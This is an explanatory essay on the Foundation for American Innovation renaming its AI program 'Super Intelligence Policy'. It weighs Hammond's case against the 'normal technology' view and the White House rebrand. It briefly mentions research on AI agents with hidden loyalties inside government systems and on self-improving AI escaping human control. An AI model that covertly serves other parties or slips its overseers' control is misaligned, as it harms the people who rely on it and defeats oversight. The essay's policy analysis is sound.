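# The Foundation for American Innovation's Super Intelligence policy team

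## What FAI announced, and who FAI is

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) is a think tank in Washington, D.C. that works mainly on technology policy. On 2 November 2026 it renamed its AI Policy program "Super Intelligence Policy" and began calling the program's staff the Super Intelligence Team, or SI Team. Samuel Hammond, the economist who directs the program, argued that the most capable AI systems have become so different from spam filters and chess engines that they need their own name, as well as new laws and concepts.

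"Super Intelligence" was already an official term. President Trump's executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to use it instead of "artificial intelligence", and the White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* website puts even school programs under that heading. Hammond uses the term more narrowly. Computer scientists and philosophers have long used the single word "superintelligence" for something more demanding than either the government or Hammond means.

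### The announcement

In *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, Hammond renames the whole AI Policy program, which he dates to April 2023. The title is a little misleading because it suggests a new unit, while the team he describes is the one he already had. He signed the post "SI Policy Director", but FAI's August staff profile, *Samuel Hammond* (2026), still lists him as director of Artificial Intelligence Policy and chief economist.

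Hammond opens his short post by recalling that in April 2023 chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT struggled with basic arithmetic. He writes that the leading models now make "Fields Medal-worthy math discoveries in an afternoon" for a few hundred dollars. (The Fields Medal is the best-known prize in mathematics, for people under 40.) He then makes the case for the name and points to his colleagues' recent work on humanoid robots, cyberattacks and encryption, AI agents with hidden loyalties inside government systems, and industry in space.

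He names no new hires and gives no budget or work plan, so it is hard to tell what the team will do differently under the new name. Three weeks after the announcement, the Foundation for American Innovation's About page still listed "frontier artificial intelligence" among its fields, and the latest quarterly update posted there covered April to June. FAI usually reports new staff in those updates, so any hires may not have been reported yet. FAI also did not change terms all at once. In October the team had already published an article on a US–China hotline "for Super Intelligence", and on 3 November, the day after the announcement, FAI filed a new article under "artificial intelligence".

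Hammond writes that FAI will keep working on the full range of AI and technology questions, and he links those words to Technology and Statecraft, a separate FAI program. That program presumably now covers the narrower kinds of AI, though he doesn't say how the work is divided. He promises that FAI will "generally avoid conflating any old algorithm" with the frontier systems, and he recommends that this and future administrations do the same.

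In a lighter postscript, Hammond concedes that changing a familiar name can be hard, and cites the Gulf of America and Twitter's rebranding as X. To ease the transition, FAI has released a Chrome extension that replaces "AI" with "SI", and "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", on every web page its user visits. Taken literally, the extension conflates the two in the way Hammond has just warned against, since it would turn an article about a spam filter into one about SI. The postscript is half-joking and the argument before it is earnest, so the inconsistency shouldn't be given much weight, but Hammond plainly expected the name to sound odd.

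### From Lincoln Network to FAI

The organization had changed its name before. It began in Silicon Valley in 2014 as Lincoln Labs, later became the Lincoln Network, and at first mostly held events that brought together people from technology and Washington. Graves and Johnson (2023) explained the present name in *Lincoln Network Becomes the Foundation for American Innovation* on 25 April 2023. Zach Graves was then executive director and is now president and chief executive; Garrett Johnson co-founded the organization and chaired its board. They wrote that "Foundation" reflected the organization's change from a network to a hub. "American" stood for optimism at a time of digital authoritarianism abroad and gloom about technology at home, and "Innovation" was meant to cover policy and government as well as technology.

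Hammond says the AI program also began in April 2023, and he is the only source for that date. In FAI's *Quarterly Activities Update, Q2 2023* (2023), Graves told supporters about the new name, three new board members and a good deal of writing on AI, but didn't mention an AI program. The program may have begun as little more than a few people working on the same subject.

By its own count in *FAI's 2025 Growth and Program Breakdown* (2026), FAI had grown to more than 30 full-time employees and 27 non-resident fellows by the start of 2026, with offices in San Francisco and Washington. AI was one of its four largest programs by funding, along with technology and telecommunications, American governance, and energy and infrastructure.

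FAI sits on the technology-friendly right. *Inc.* magazine profiled it in 2025 under the title "Meet the Rave-Throwing Think Tank Shaping the Tech Right", and the Foundation for American Innovation (2025) recommended the profile to supporters as "suitably titled". FAI runs a Conservative AI Policy Fellowship, an eight-week part-time course for conservative policy professionals in Washington. Dean Ball, one of its best-known AI writers, joined in August 2025 from the Trump White House, where he had played a key role in drafting the administration's AI Action Plan, according to FAI's *Dean Ball to join FAI as Senior Fellow* (2025). FAI does not support everything that carries the president's name, however. In its update for the second quarter, the Foundation for American Innovation (2026) promoted an article by Hammond and his colleague Blaine Dillingham called "The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is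 a Disaster".

FAI is a public charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. Donors can deduct their gifts, and in return the law limits how much FAI may lobby. In March 2026 it launched a sister organization, FAI Action, under the looser rules of section 501(c)(4), to push for energy and AI legislation (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026). The two are separate legal entities, and gifts to FAI Action are not deductible. FAI's funding comes from foundations, individuals and companies, including AI developers.

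The Foundation for American Innovation has an "open voice" policy, whereas many think tanks expect their staff to speak with one voice. FAI's staff may hold their own views, endorse positions and disagree with one another in public, so long as this fits FAI's work, values and mission. FAI itself generally takes no positions. Hammond writes as "we" throughout the announcement, and renaming a program is an institutional act. But under the policy, his claims about what AI can do don't commit anyone else at FAI, and his colleagues are free to criticize the new name publicly.

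### The team and its director

The team publishes a newsletter, *Policy Gradients*. The name is a pun on policy gradient methods in machine learning, which improve a system's behavior (its "policy") through many small adjustments, each in the direction that earns more reward. In FAI's *About Policy Gradients*, the team calls governing AI a "moving-target problem" because a written law captures only what earlier technology could do. The team writes for the people who build AI and the people who make rules for it, and says it is "not neutral on what comes next".

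The fullest recent picture of the staff comes from July 2026, when Drayson, in *Updates from the AI Team*, went through who was working on what. Geneva Kirk Drayson, a research fellow, had herself just joined. Her update names seven resident staff, counting Hammond and herself, along with three non-resident fellows, so this is a small group with a wide range of subjects:

- Daniel King works on data centers and the other infrastructure AI needs, and on federal money for testing AI. He planned to turn next to AI in space.
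- Blaine Dillingham writes about surveillance and about how AI could concentrate power in a few hands.
- Vinny Pimpale starts from the possibility that AI begins to improve itself and works backwards to what would follow. His first subject is nuclear deterrence, which he argues a gap in AI capabilities could endanger.
- Emerson Alden and the non-resident fellow Amelia Michael study industrial robots. They found that the United States is not competitive in making them, but that Japan and Europe are, and that most of the parts are available outside China.
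- Farrell Gregory, also non-resident, wrote with Hammond about how China's central government and its provinces steer money and effort into AI.
- Wrena Sproat manages the program and runs the conservative fellowship.

Some of the younger staff have technical backgrounds. Pimpale used to evaluate AI models and later worked at a startup that built training environments for them, according to FAI's *Govind Pimpale* (Vinny is a nickname). Dillingham used to be a machine learning programmer and has also worked as a litigation assistant, according to FAI's *Blaine Dillingham* (2026).

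The July update also announced that Ball was leaving to become Head of Strategic Futures at OpenAI, though he would stay on at FAI as a non-resident senior fellow. The team was looking for a senior fellow to cover cybersecurity and AI. Cyberattacks and encryption figure prominently in the November announcement, but Hammond doesn't mention whether anyone has filled the post. The continuity is clearer on robots and space. Drayson reported a new Physical Intelligence project, on the law and supply chains of robotics, four months before Hammond cited robots as a reason for the new name.

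Hammond came to AI from economics and social policy. He worked on regional development as an economist for the Canadian government and was a graduate research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute at George Mason University. He then directed social policy at the Niskanen Center, a moderate Washington think tank where he is still a senior fellow.

His writing on AI has mostly been about its effects on government. In "Common Sense on AI", a 2023 essay for the journal *American Affairs*, he and Jon Askonas, then a senior fellow at FAI, sought a course between what Graves, in FAI's summary, called "fearmongering about superintelligence" and short-sighted laissez-faire. The same summer, Hammond advised a Commerce Department agency to keep the strictest rules for the most powerful systems, especially those not yet built. Later that year, in *AI and Leviathan*, a series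 of essays in his personal newsletter, *Second Best*, he argued that AI in private hands could outpace the governments meant to police it unless they adopted it too. The 2026 announcement builds on the distinction in his advice to the Commerce Department three years earlier, when he wanted to treat the most powerful systems separately but did not yet have a separate name for them.

### Frontier models, agents and superintelligence

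An AI model is a program whose behavior comes mostly from training on huge amounts of data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The frontier models of April 2023 no longer qualify, and a law that used the term without a fixed test would cover different systems each year.

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps with little human direction. Typically, a model is given a goal and runs in a loop. It chooses an action, such as searching the web or running a program, and uses the result to choose the next one, until it judges the goal met or runs out of time or money. If asked why a piece of software crashes, a chatbot offers an explanation, while an agent can open the code, reproduce the crash, try a repair, run the tests and start again if they fail. The underlying model may be identical,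 but the agent also has tools, memory of what it has tried, and permission to act. This is why people who worry about what AI might do, rather than what it might say, worry mostly about agents.

Recursive self-improvement means AI doing the research and engineering that produces more capable AI, which then does the same. AI that only speeds up human researchers is a weaker form, since people still choose the problems and judge the results. The full form requires AI to do enough of the work for each generation to build the next. It is an open question whether the steps would then get faster, or slow down as the problems got harder.

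The idea goes back to I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes. In "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965), Good imagined a machine that could far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Good put the superhuman machine before the explosion, but the explosion could start first, because a system that was very good at AI research could set it off even if it were mediocre at everything else. Hammond seems to have something like this in mind when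 he writes that the prospect of SI automating its own research has made "true Super Intelligence" an urgent question.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the older word its usual meaning. His 1998 paper "How Long Before Superintelligence?" defined it as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. This excluded companies and the scientific community, which can do things no individual can but are not intellects, and which do worse than one person at some tasks, such as holding a conversation. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) also required breadth, which rules out a chess program however well it plays. Under the book's definition, a superintelligence might think as people do but far faster, think in a qualitatively better way, or consist of many lesser minds organized so well that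 together they far outperform anything that exists today.

Hammond's definition is less demanding. FAI uses SI to mean persistent, goal-directed agents that "exceed human experts along multiple dimensions" and may soon surpass people in every cognitive domain. The older standard, surpassing people in every domain, is only a forecast here, so an agent can qualify without meeting it. An agent that writes software and finds security holes better than experts, but fails at tasks an ordinary office worker can do, already counts as Super Intelligence under FAI's definition. Bostrom's definition would exclude both that agent and the chess program.

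## FAI's case for treating Super Intelligence as its own subject

Hammond argues from his definition to the conclusion that Super Intelligence is a policy subject of its own in only a few paragraphs. The argument is better than its length suggests, though he relies on a physicist's essay for more than it can support.

### The argument

Hammond begins with a one-sentence complaint that "artificial intelligence" is too broad a term. This is a serious problem for anyone drafting a rule, because the term covers both a program that sorts junk mail and an agent that can break into a power company's network. A single rule for both would be either absurdly strict for the junk mail program or too loose to do anything about the agent.

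In Hammond's definition of Super Intelligence, "persistent" excludes a program that answers once and stops, and "goal-directed" excludes one that only sorts or labels. The requirement to exceed experts "along multiple dimensions" excludes the chess engine, which beats every grandmaster but can do nothing else. Hammond doesn't say what counts as a dimension or how many are enough. He presumably means fields of expertise, such as mathematics and computer security, which would exclude high-frequency trading programs. If speed and breadth of attention also counted, these programs would have qualified many years ago, because they pursue profit for as long as the market is open, react faster than any human trader and watch far more prices at once.

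Hammond then argues that today's frontier models already meet the definition, and his evidence matches it closely. The models show persistence by working in large teams on one problem for weeks without tiring. They operate whatever tools and programs they have access to, which is most of what pursuing a goal on a computer involves. They exploit software flaws that went unnoticed for decades and increasingly make significant new contributions to science, so they might outdo experts in at least two fields. How far they do so in mathematics is discussed later. Hammond concludes that the models are superintelligent "by any commonsense definition". "Any" is too strong, because Bostrom's definition is also reasonable and, by Hammond's own account, the models don't yet surpass people at everything.

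Hammond also defines SI as a kind of agent, but then says that frontier *models* are SI. A model in a chat window, without an agent's tools and standing goal, isn't persistent in any useful sense. By his definition, SI is a property of the model together with those tools and that goal, so a policy for SI has to deal with the businesses that deploy agents as well as the companies that train models.

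Hammond argues that a large enough increase in quantity eventually becomes a difference in kind, an idea he takes from the physicist Philip Anderson. He acknowledges that the basic design of AI systems has barely changed and that they are still deep neural networks that learn from enormous quantities of data. If his argument holds, SI policy is not just AI policy applied to stronger models, and treating it as an extension of the last decade's debates over social media algorithms is what he calls a category mistake.

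### What Anderson argued

Anderson (1972), in *More Is Different*, defended his own branch of physics, which studies large collections of particles. Some particle physicists thought that they alone worked on fundamental questions, since everything else obeys the laws they study. Anderson agreed that everything obeys those laws, but denied that anyone could work out the rest of the world from them. He argued that large and complex systems have properties of their own, and that finding the right concepts for those properties is as fundamental as anything in particle physics.

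His simplest example is ammonia, whose molecule is a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. Quantum mechanics allows the nitrogen to pass through the base to the other side, which turns the pyramid inside out. This happens about 30 billion times a second. Any state of the molecule that stays the same over time must therefore be an equal mixture of the two pyramids. The mixture is symmetrical, as are the laws that govern it.

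Anderson then moves to bigger molecules. Hydrogen phosphide is a similar pyramid with twice the weight, and it flips at a tenth of the rate. Nobody had observed the heavier phosphorus trifluoride flipping at a measurable rate, although in theory it must happen eventually. Sugar has about 40 atoms, and at that size the idea of flipping stops making sense. Every sugar molecule that a living thing makes spirals in the same direction and stays that way. The same equations govern all these molecules, and Anderson called the symmetry laws "not repealed, but broken". But a chemist who studies sugar has to think about left-handed and right-handed molecules instead of flipping.

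Such new behavior can be very hard to foresee. Physicists had all the basic laws they needed to explain superconductivity, the flow of electricity without resistance, for 30 years before anyone explained it. This part of the analogy suits AI well, because the engineers who train a large model know every operation the network performs but still have to test it to find out what it can do.

### Whether the point carries over to law

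The step from physics to policy is weaker. Hammond quotes Anderson's remark that each level of complexity needs "entirely new laws, concepts, and generalizations", then asks policymakers for the same. But Anderson's laws are regularities in nature, which hold whether or not anyone writes them down, whereas legislators choose theirs and can often apply an old law to a new thing. Fraud, for example, was a crime before the telephone and remained one when people committed it by telephone. Physics can't show whether existing law can cope with agents, so lawyers have to check statute by statute.

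Anderson also insisted that the lower-level laws still hold. In policy, the parallel would be that the law of contracts, liability and computer crime still covers agents, with some new concepts added. That supports additions to AI policy, but treating Super Intelligence as a separate subject needs a further argument. Anderson himself wrote that there may be no useful comparison between complexity in physics or chemistry and complexity in culture and biology, beyond the general point that it's easier to take a system apart than to predict it from its pieces.

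Another difficulty is that the molecules' flipping fades out gradually between ammonia and sugar, and Anderson finds a mathematically sharp change only in the limit of an infinitely large system. If AI models also change gradually, there is no natural point at which one becomes Super Intelligence, and whoever writes a legal definition will have to choose a threshold.

Still, Anderson didn't quite keep to his own warning, and ended the essay with two examples from economics. One was Marx's claim that differences in quantity become differences in quality. The other was an exchange in which F. Scott Fitzgerald says that the rich are different from other people, and Ernest Hemingway replies that they have more money. Legislators have mostly agreed with Hemingway, taxing the rich at higher rates under the same income tax. But they sometimes treat a difference in size as a difference in kind. After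 the 2008 financial crisis, Congress put the largest US banks under stricter supervision because the failure of one could bring down others, a danger that even a badly run small bank seldom poses.

In the banking case, lawmakers could name the problem that size had created. Hammond similarly needs to identify a property of agents that existing AI policy misses. He tries to do this with examples that include threats to encryption and agents with hidden loyalties. His case for a separate subject depends much more on these examples than on Anderson.

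When Hammond calls comparing agents to social media algorithms a category mistake, he seems to mean that the algorithms are a poor precedent, and he has a point. A feed algorithm ranks things that people have posted, so the debates over it concerned speech, attention, children, and who answers for other people's words. Those debates offer little help with an agent that breaks into a network. The charge is too strong if he means it in the philosopher's sense, where a category mistake is a kind of nonsense, like asking what the number seven weighs. Agents and social media algorithms are both software that learns from data, so it makes sense to compare them.

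### Better than experts now, better than everyone soon

Hammond's definition sets two thresholds. He says agents have already passed the lower one, which tests can confirm or refute, at least in principle. The higher one is surpassing people in "literally every cognitive domain", which he only predicts. That prediction combines several forecasts.

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) identifies three beliefs that people who expect superintelligence soon tend to hold together. They think that AI will automate most of the work of building better AI within a few years, that this will quickly produce systems far beyond the best humans at virtually every cognitive task, and that those systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive. Each belief combines a direction with a speed and a scale, so a person can agree with Hammond about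 where AI is heading and still doubt that it will get there soon.

Much of Hammond's case does not depend on these forecasts and would hold even if AI stopped improving now. If agents find security holes better than specialists do, that is reason enough to protect water systems against them. A government agency should test an agent before giving it access to files, even if the agent does half of a clerk's tasks very badly. The advice to stop grouping frontier systems with old algorithms also depends only on AI reaching the lower threshold.

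His larger conclusions depend on stronger assumptions about what SI will be able to do. He expects people to recognize its governance as "perhaps the most important policy question of our time". Software that outdoes specialists in mathematics and computer security is important, but so are nuclear weapons and pandemics. It's hard to see why SI should outrank them unless the systems will surpass people at nearly everything, or at least start improving themselves without people. The call for "entirely new laws" also depends on such an assumption. Legislators can respond to better hacking tools by amending the law on hacking, but they might have to start again if they faced agents able to do any job.

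The computer scientist Cal Newport rejects the higher threshold. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) argues that nobody knows how to build superintelligent machines, that they are many key innovations away if they are possible at all, and that scaling up language models won't be nearly enough. He regards recursive self-improvement as a futurist's trope from the 1960s. Even if he is right about all of this, it doesn't affect the half of Hammond's case that rests on the lower threshold. Because the same word covers both current and future systems, the two can easily sound as if they disagree about current systems when they mainly disagree about future ones. Hammond's phrase "true Super Intelligence" suggests that he has noticed this ambiguity.

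### Whether FAI keeps to its own definition

Much of the work in Drayson's July update falls outside Hammond's definition of Super Intelligence. Neither an industrial robot that repeats one weld nor a camera that reads license plates is a persistent agent that outperforms experts in several fields. *Announcing FAI's Physical Intelligence Project* says the robotics team sits under the AI team, so it has become a branch of Super Intelligence Policy.

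That project also fits awkwardly with the demand for new laws. FAI says the legal obstacles to autonomous machines come from many existing regulations, often in fields far from robotics. It grants that few of these rules arose without a reason and that many have, or once had, good ones. It proposes that people from several disciplines carefully revise them. This sounds sensible, and a lot like ordinary applied policy.

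Hammond could fairly answer that a program's name describes its main subject, and that the program can also cover related topics. Data centers belong because agents run on them, and nuclear deterrence belongs because self-improving AI could upset it. Surveillance is harder to justify this way, since much of it relies on older image recognition. This doesn't refute his argument, because agents could need their own policy even if FAI miscategorizes its work, but it does leave the program with less of the "conceptual clarity" that Hammond recommends to presidents.

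For anyone who installs the browser extension, the best-known essay against Hammond's position appears as "SI as Normal Technology".

### The "normal technology" view

Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, wrote that essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool, that people can and should stay in control of it, and that this doesn't require drastic policy. They don't mean that AI is minor, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they apply the view to "the whole umbrella of technologies" that people call AI, which is the opposite of Hammond's approach.

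Narayanan and Kapoor see a long series of steps between a better model and a changed society. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and eventually organizations and laws adapt. Most of these steps happen at human speed. Nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electricity had yet to show up in productivity figures, because factory owners had to redesign their factories before they gained much from it. This is why Narayanan and Kapoor don't regard a laboratory breakthrough as evidence against their view. They are consistent about this. When the disappointing GPT-5 won some readers over, they told those readers that they had probably misunderstood the thesis.

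Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay goes further and rejects superintelligence as a guide to policy. They argue that intelligence doesn't lie on a single scale, and that policy should focus instead on power, the ability to change one's surroundings. People owe most of their power to knowledge and tools. A modern person would seem superintelligent to someone from before technology, though their brains are much the same. They see AI as another tool, so they think AI acting alone should be compared with people using AI. They also think chance affects some tasks so much that skilled people are already close to the limit of performance. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right about either, Hammond's claim about "literally every cognitive domain"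 is wrong, however good agents become at mathematics.

The disagreement affects policy. If a superintelligence is coming, it makes sense to keep the most powerful models in a few hands, a policy Narayanan and Kapoor call nonproliferation. But if AI is a normal technology, concentrating it in a few companies and governments is one of the main dangers. They prefer resilience, by which they mean strengthening society's defenses so that it can absorb harm from any source. To keep capable systems from gaining power, they would use tools that engineers already know, such as monitoring, automatic shutoffs and giving each program access only to what its task requires.

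They also find the comparison with social media useful, though Hammond dismisses it. They call social media feeds "a kind of AI" and contrast them with cars. When a vehicle fails, investigators can usually work out why, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers. Harm from a feed is very hard to trace to the product, and regulators have been slow to act. Some uses of AI will resemble cars in this respect and others will resemble feeds. An agent that damages a company's systems raises the same question of who caused what, so the social media debates may be relevant there too.

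Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, with an example that challenges Hammond's argument. Fuzzers are programs that feed software huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. They have found flaws on a superhuman scale for years, are free to download, and are standard tools for defenders. So software can exceed human experts without needing a new branch of policy. Hammond's best answer is probably that a fuzzer isn't an agent. It finds the crash, but a person has to exploit the flaw, while an agent can use the flaw to break in and then go on to the next machine.

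### How the two sides have moved closer

Narayanan has since qualified the thesis. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine learning conference in July that the framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. He also agreed with one version of the claim that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is already here. He thinks existing models are capable enough to transform the economy, but that institutions will need decades to make use of them. This is not very far from Hammond's "already", though on a much slower timeline.

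Part of the delay comes from the agents themselves. Narayanan's group tested models released over about two years for reliability: whether an agent succeeds every time, handles small changes, detects its own failures, and fails without doing lasting damage. Accuracy rose sharply over the period, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent can therefore beat experts on a test and still be too unreliable to leave alone with a company's database. Hammond's definition covers whether agents exceed experts, but not how dependably they do so.

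In the same talk, Narayanan distinguished recursive self-improvement, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence, and argued that none of them implies any of the others. A system that improved itself in a laboratory would still have to wait years for the results of clinical trials. On 10 November, eight days after FAI's announcement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) criticized the belief that superintelligence will remove such obstacles. It was nearly as critical of people who point to the obstacles without asking whether drug testing could be faster.

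FAI could make a good reply on security, because slow adoption protects jobs much better than it protects computer networks. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay on government intervention, Kapoor and Narayanan admit that attackers don't have to wait for organizations to adapt. They rely on defenders keeping up, with AI-assisted testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, and they concede that the federal government has been bad at organizing such work. FAI could accept most of that program as SI policy.

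The essay was a response to the journalist Derek Thompson, who asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) whether AI is normal. By Kapoor and Narayanan's account, Thompson agrees with them about jobs but considers AI abnormal because its risks emerge in ways that even developers don't foresee. That is closer to Anderson's real point than anything Hammond takes from him. *AI is not normal technology*, a rebuttal on the forum LessWrong, adds that a technology can have gradual effects and still be unlike its predecessors. It also says that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct anyway, so rejecting their picture of AI doesn't automatically lead to Hammond's policies.

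The most useful concession for FAI comes from Narayanan, who wrote in a short note in September 2026 that full recursive self-improvement is where human control could break down. He called this closed loop "arguably a much more important and tractable target for regulation" than superintelligence. A rule about it would affect a handful of frontier developers and leave ordinary software such as spam filters alone, so he too sees a case for some policy that applies only at the frontier. But he would aim that policy at a process. An inspector could ask a company whether people still oversee its research, but would find it much harder to establish that an agent exceeds human experts along multiple dimensions. FAI can cite Narayanan to support having a separate subject, but not to support calling it Super Intelligence.

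## The White House's wider use of the name, and the objections to it

President Trump was looking for a replacement for "artificial intelligence" more than a year before FAI renamed its program. At first he mainly disliked the word "artificial", rather than thinking the term undersold what the models could do. Since September 2026 his administration has used "Super Intelligence" for every kind of AI, so the government and Hammond now apply the term to very different sets of systems. Most critics of the name object to the government's use of it, but some of their objections also apply to FAI's.

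### From a dislike of "artificial" to an executive order

In *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*, Hendrix (2026) recalls first noticing Trump's complaint about the name "artificial intelligence" in July 2025, when Trump launched the AI Action Plan that Dean Ball had helped draft. Trump said that he couldn't stand the name and that the technology was "pure genius". Hendrix took this for an improvised riff, but in December 2025 Trump floated "supreme intelligence" while signing an order that directed the Justice Department to fight state AI laws.

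On 19 September 2026, Trump opened a poll on Truth Social, his social network, with "Superior", "Extreme" and "Supreme" Intelligence among the choices. Three days later, he announced another name in a speech to the United Nations General Assembly. *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* (Walker, 2026) reports that he declared all US documents would say "Super Intelligence" from then on and hoped the rest of the world's would too. "Let's see if I have any power," he added. His reason was the same as it had been 14 months earlier. *'Artificial' or 'super'?* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes him telling the UN that the word "artificial" makes intelligence fake, when it is "actually amazing".

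Officials adopted the new term without waiting for a formal order. A State Department official told American diplomats to change every reference in their documents and positions. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, used the term at the UN the next day.

Trump signed the White House's order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), on 29 September. He had just met technology executives at the White House, and they signed a separate accord, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. By 4 October he had given the name to a new body, the "Super Intelligence Force". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Carter (2026) in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence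 Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. On 8 October, Trump wrote on Truth Social that anyone who still said "artificial intelligence" was "THE ENEMY".

### What the order asks of agencies, and what FAI asks of presidents

The order gives a better reason for the change than Trump's dislike of a word. As quoted in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), it says that American technologies now "far exceed what was envisioned" when people first spoke of artificial intelligence. It says frontier systems "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence" and help people achieve things in science and medicine that were previously impossible. It adds that, as these systems improve, they increasingly represent "a new era of Super Intelligence".

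This is close to Hammond's argument, since both start from the frontier models and conclude that the old name no longer fits them. The order's reasons would support a new name only for those models, but it gives the name to everything that federal law already defines as artificial intelligence, including many systems without those models' abilities. For example, a program that predicts which tax returns contain errors is Super Intelligence under the order, though it automates only one discrete aspect of human intelligence.

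Agencies have to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. Dickey writes in *AI by any other name?* that they don't have to rewrite existing regulations, contracts or historical documents. The statutes still say "artificial intelligence", although the order also told Trump's science adviser to propose legislation.

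The oddest instruction is that the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the older term "in any applicable setting". Taken literally, this would be hard to follow, because agencies administer laws that contain the term and answer letters from people who use it. It presumably means little more than that officials shouldn't repeat the term. Some officials also correct others who use it. On 13 November, when every flight in the United States was grounded, a reporter asked Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin whether AI might be the cause. "We call it 'SI' around here, remember," Mullin replied, before saying that he couldn't rule anything out. Hendrix thought that he almost seemed to be joking. Both the question and the answer could have referred to a frontier agent or to an old scheduling program, because the order gives the new term all the vagueness of the old one.

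FAI adopted the name five weeks after the order. Hammond doesn't mention the order, but his advice that "this and any future presidential administration" avoid conflating old algorithms with frontier systems is a polite criticism of it. An administration that reserved "Super Intelligence" for frontier systems would need another name for spam filters and tax software. The obvious choice is "artificial intelligence", which the order directs agencies not to use, so Trump would have to amend the order to follow Hammond's advice.

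FAI still says "AI" for the rest of the field, which by the president's standard makes it an enemy. But its browser extension makes the same change to web pages that the order requires agencies to make to their own. The post doesn't make clear whether Hammond hoped to give the president's word a more useful meaning or mainly wanted to align with the White House. A think tank on the technology-friendly right could easily have both aims. FAI's renaming seems to have drawn no published reaction.

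### Whether the name is an advertisement

Because "super" is a word of praise, using it in an official name helps promote the industry. Parts of the order also read like marketing, such as the phrase "limitless opportunities" and the tribute to "American innovators". Like a company introducing a new brand, Trump told the UN that the new name "sounds much better".

Some of the people who sell the technology quickly adopted the name. Elon Musk said on 4 October that he would change the name of SpaceX's AI unit from SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI. Jensen Huang, who ran the chipmaker Nvidia until mid-November, defended the term and Trump's reasons for it in a television interview on 14 October. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, used it on the company's third-quarter earnings call with investors, where a flattering name for the product is especially useful.

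Still, this is weak evidence that the companies wanted the name. Hendrix describes the early adopters as close allies of Trump, and Trump calls people the enemy for not using his preferred term, which gives executives a reason to use it whether or not it helps their sales. As far as the record since July 2025 shows, the idea came from Trump, and his first reasons were about how the word "artificial" made him feel.

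The word would also be an odd choice for an advertisement, because people who fear the technology have used it at least as much as people who sell it. A name that suggests great power can attract customers, but it can also make legislators want to restrict the product. Even within the industry, the word often comes with a warning. Giella quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are in every field. Trump himself said on 4 December that the technology "might be too super" at times and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that".

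This objection has some force against FAI too. The government's label flatters all AI makers equally, including those that make spam filters. Hammond would reserve it for the most capable agents, which come from a handful of companies, and FAI takes some of its money from AI developers. He would probably answer that putting their products in a class that needs new laws doesn't help those companies. That is fair if the laws he has in mind constrain the developers, but if they mostly remove obstacles for them, the label is closer to free publicity.

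### Whether it distracts from binding rules

A critic can fairly ask why the administration put its effort into a name. The September order governs the words federal employees use and places no duty on any AI company. The accord that executives signed the same day is voluntary, and Trump had spent part of the previous year trying to stop states from regulating AI.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made this criticism with a joke. On 30 September, the day after Trump's order, he signed an order directing state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence", "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal government". *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) calls this an "executive order declaring the obvious" and adds that super intelligence "is clearly not coming from the White House".

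In the same announcement, Newsom listed several new laws. California employers may no longer rely only on AI to discipline or fire someone, and they must disclose when AI causes a mass layoff. Doctors can use their own judgment when an AI tool is part of a patient's care. Nobody may delete the digital watermark that identifies AI-generated material, and lawyers can't hand their core legal work over to AI. Gene synthesis companies must check their customers' identities and the genetic material they send out. Newsom made the announcement to contrast California with Washington, and the contrast is a good one, though he had obvious political reasons for drawing it.

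The two orders don't legally conflict, because Trump's binds federal agencies and Newsom's binds California's. Neither governs what private individuals say. Newsom's release says the name is now settled "permanently", but a later governor can revoke the order.

Newsom's example also weakens the claim that names distract from rules, since he signed an order about terminology and a stack of binding laws on the same day. The new name hasn't stopped all federal work either. According to Giella, the task force under Clayton has issued guidance on AI compliance. Guidance is weaker than law, but the few hours it takes to draft an order about vocabulary are unlikely to explain the lack of federal law. A stronger version of the objection is that the name draws attention away from regulation. Reporters and politicians have spent months discussing what to call the technology, which would have been convenient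 for a president who wanted to avoid the subject of regulation. There's no good evidence that Trump planned this.

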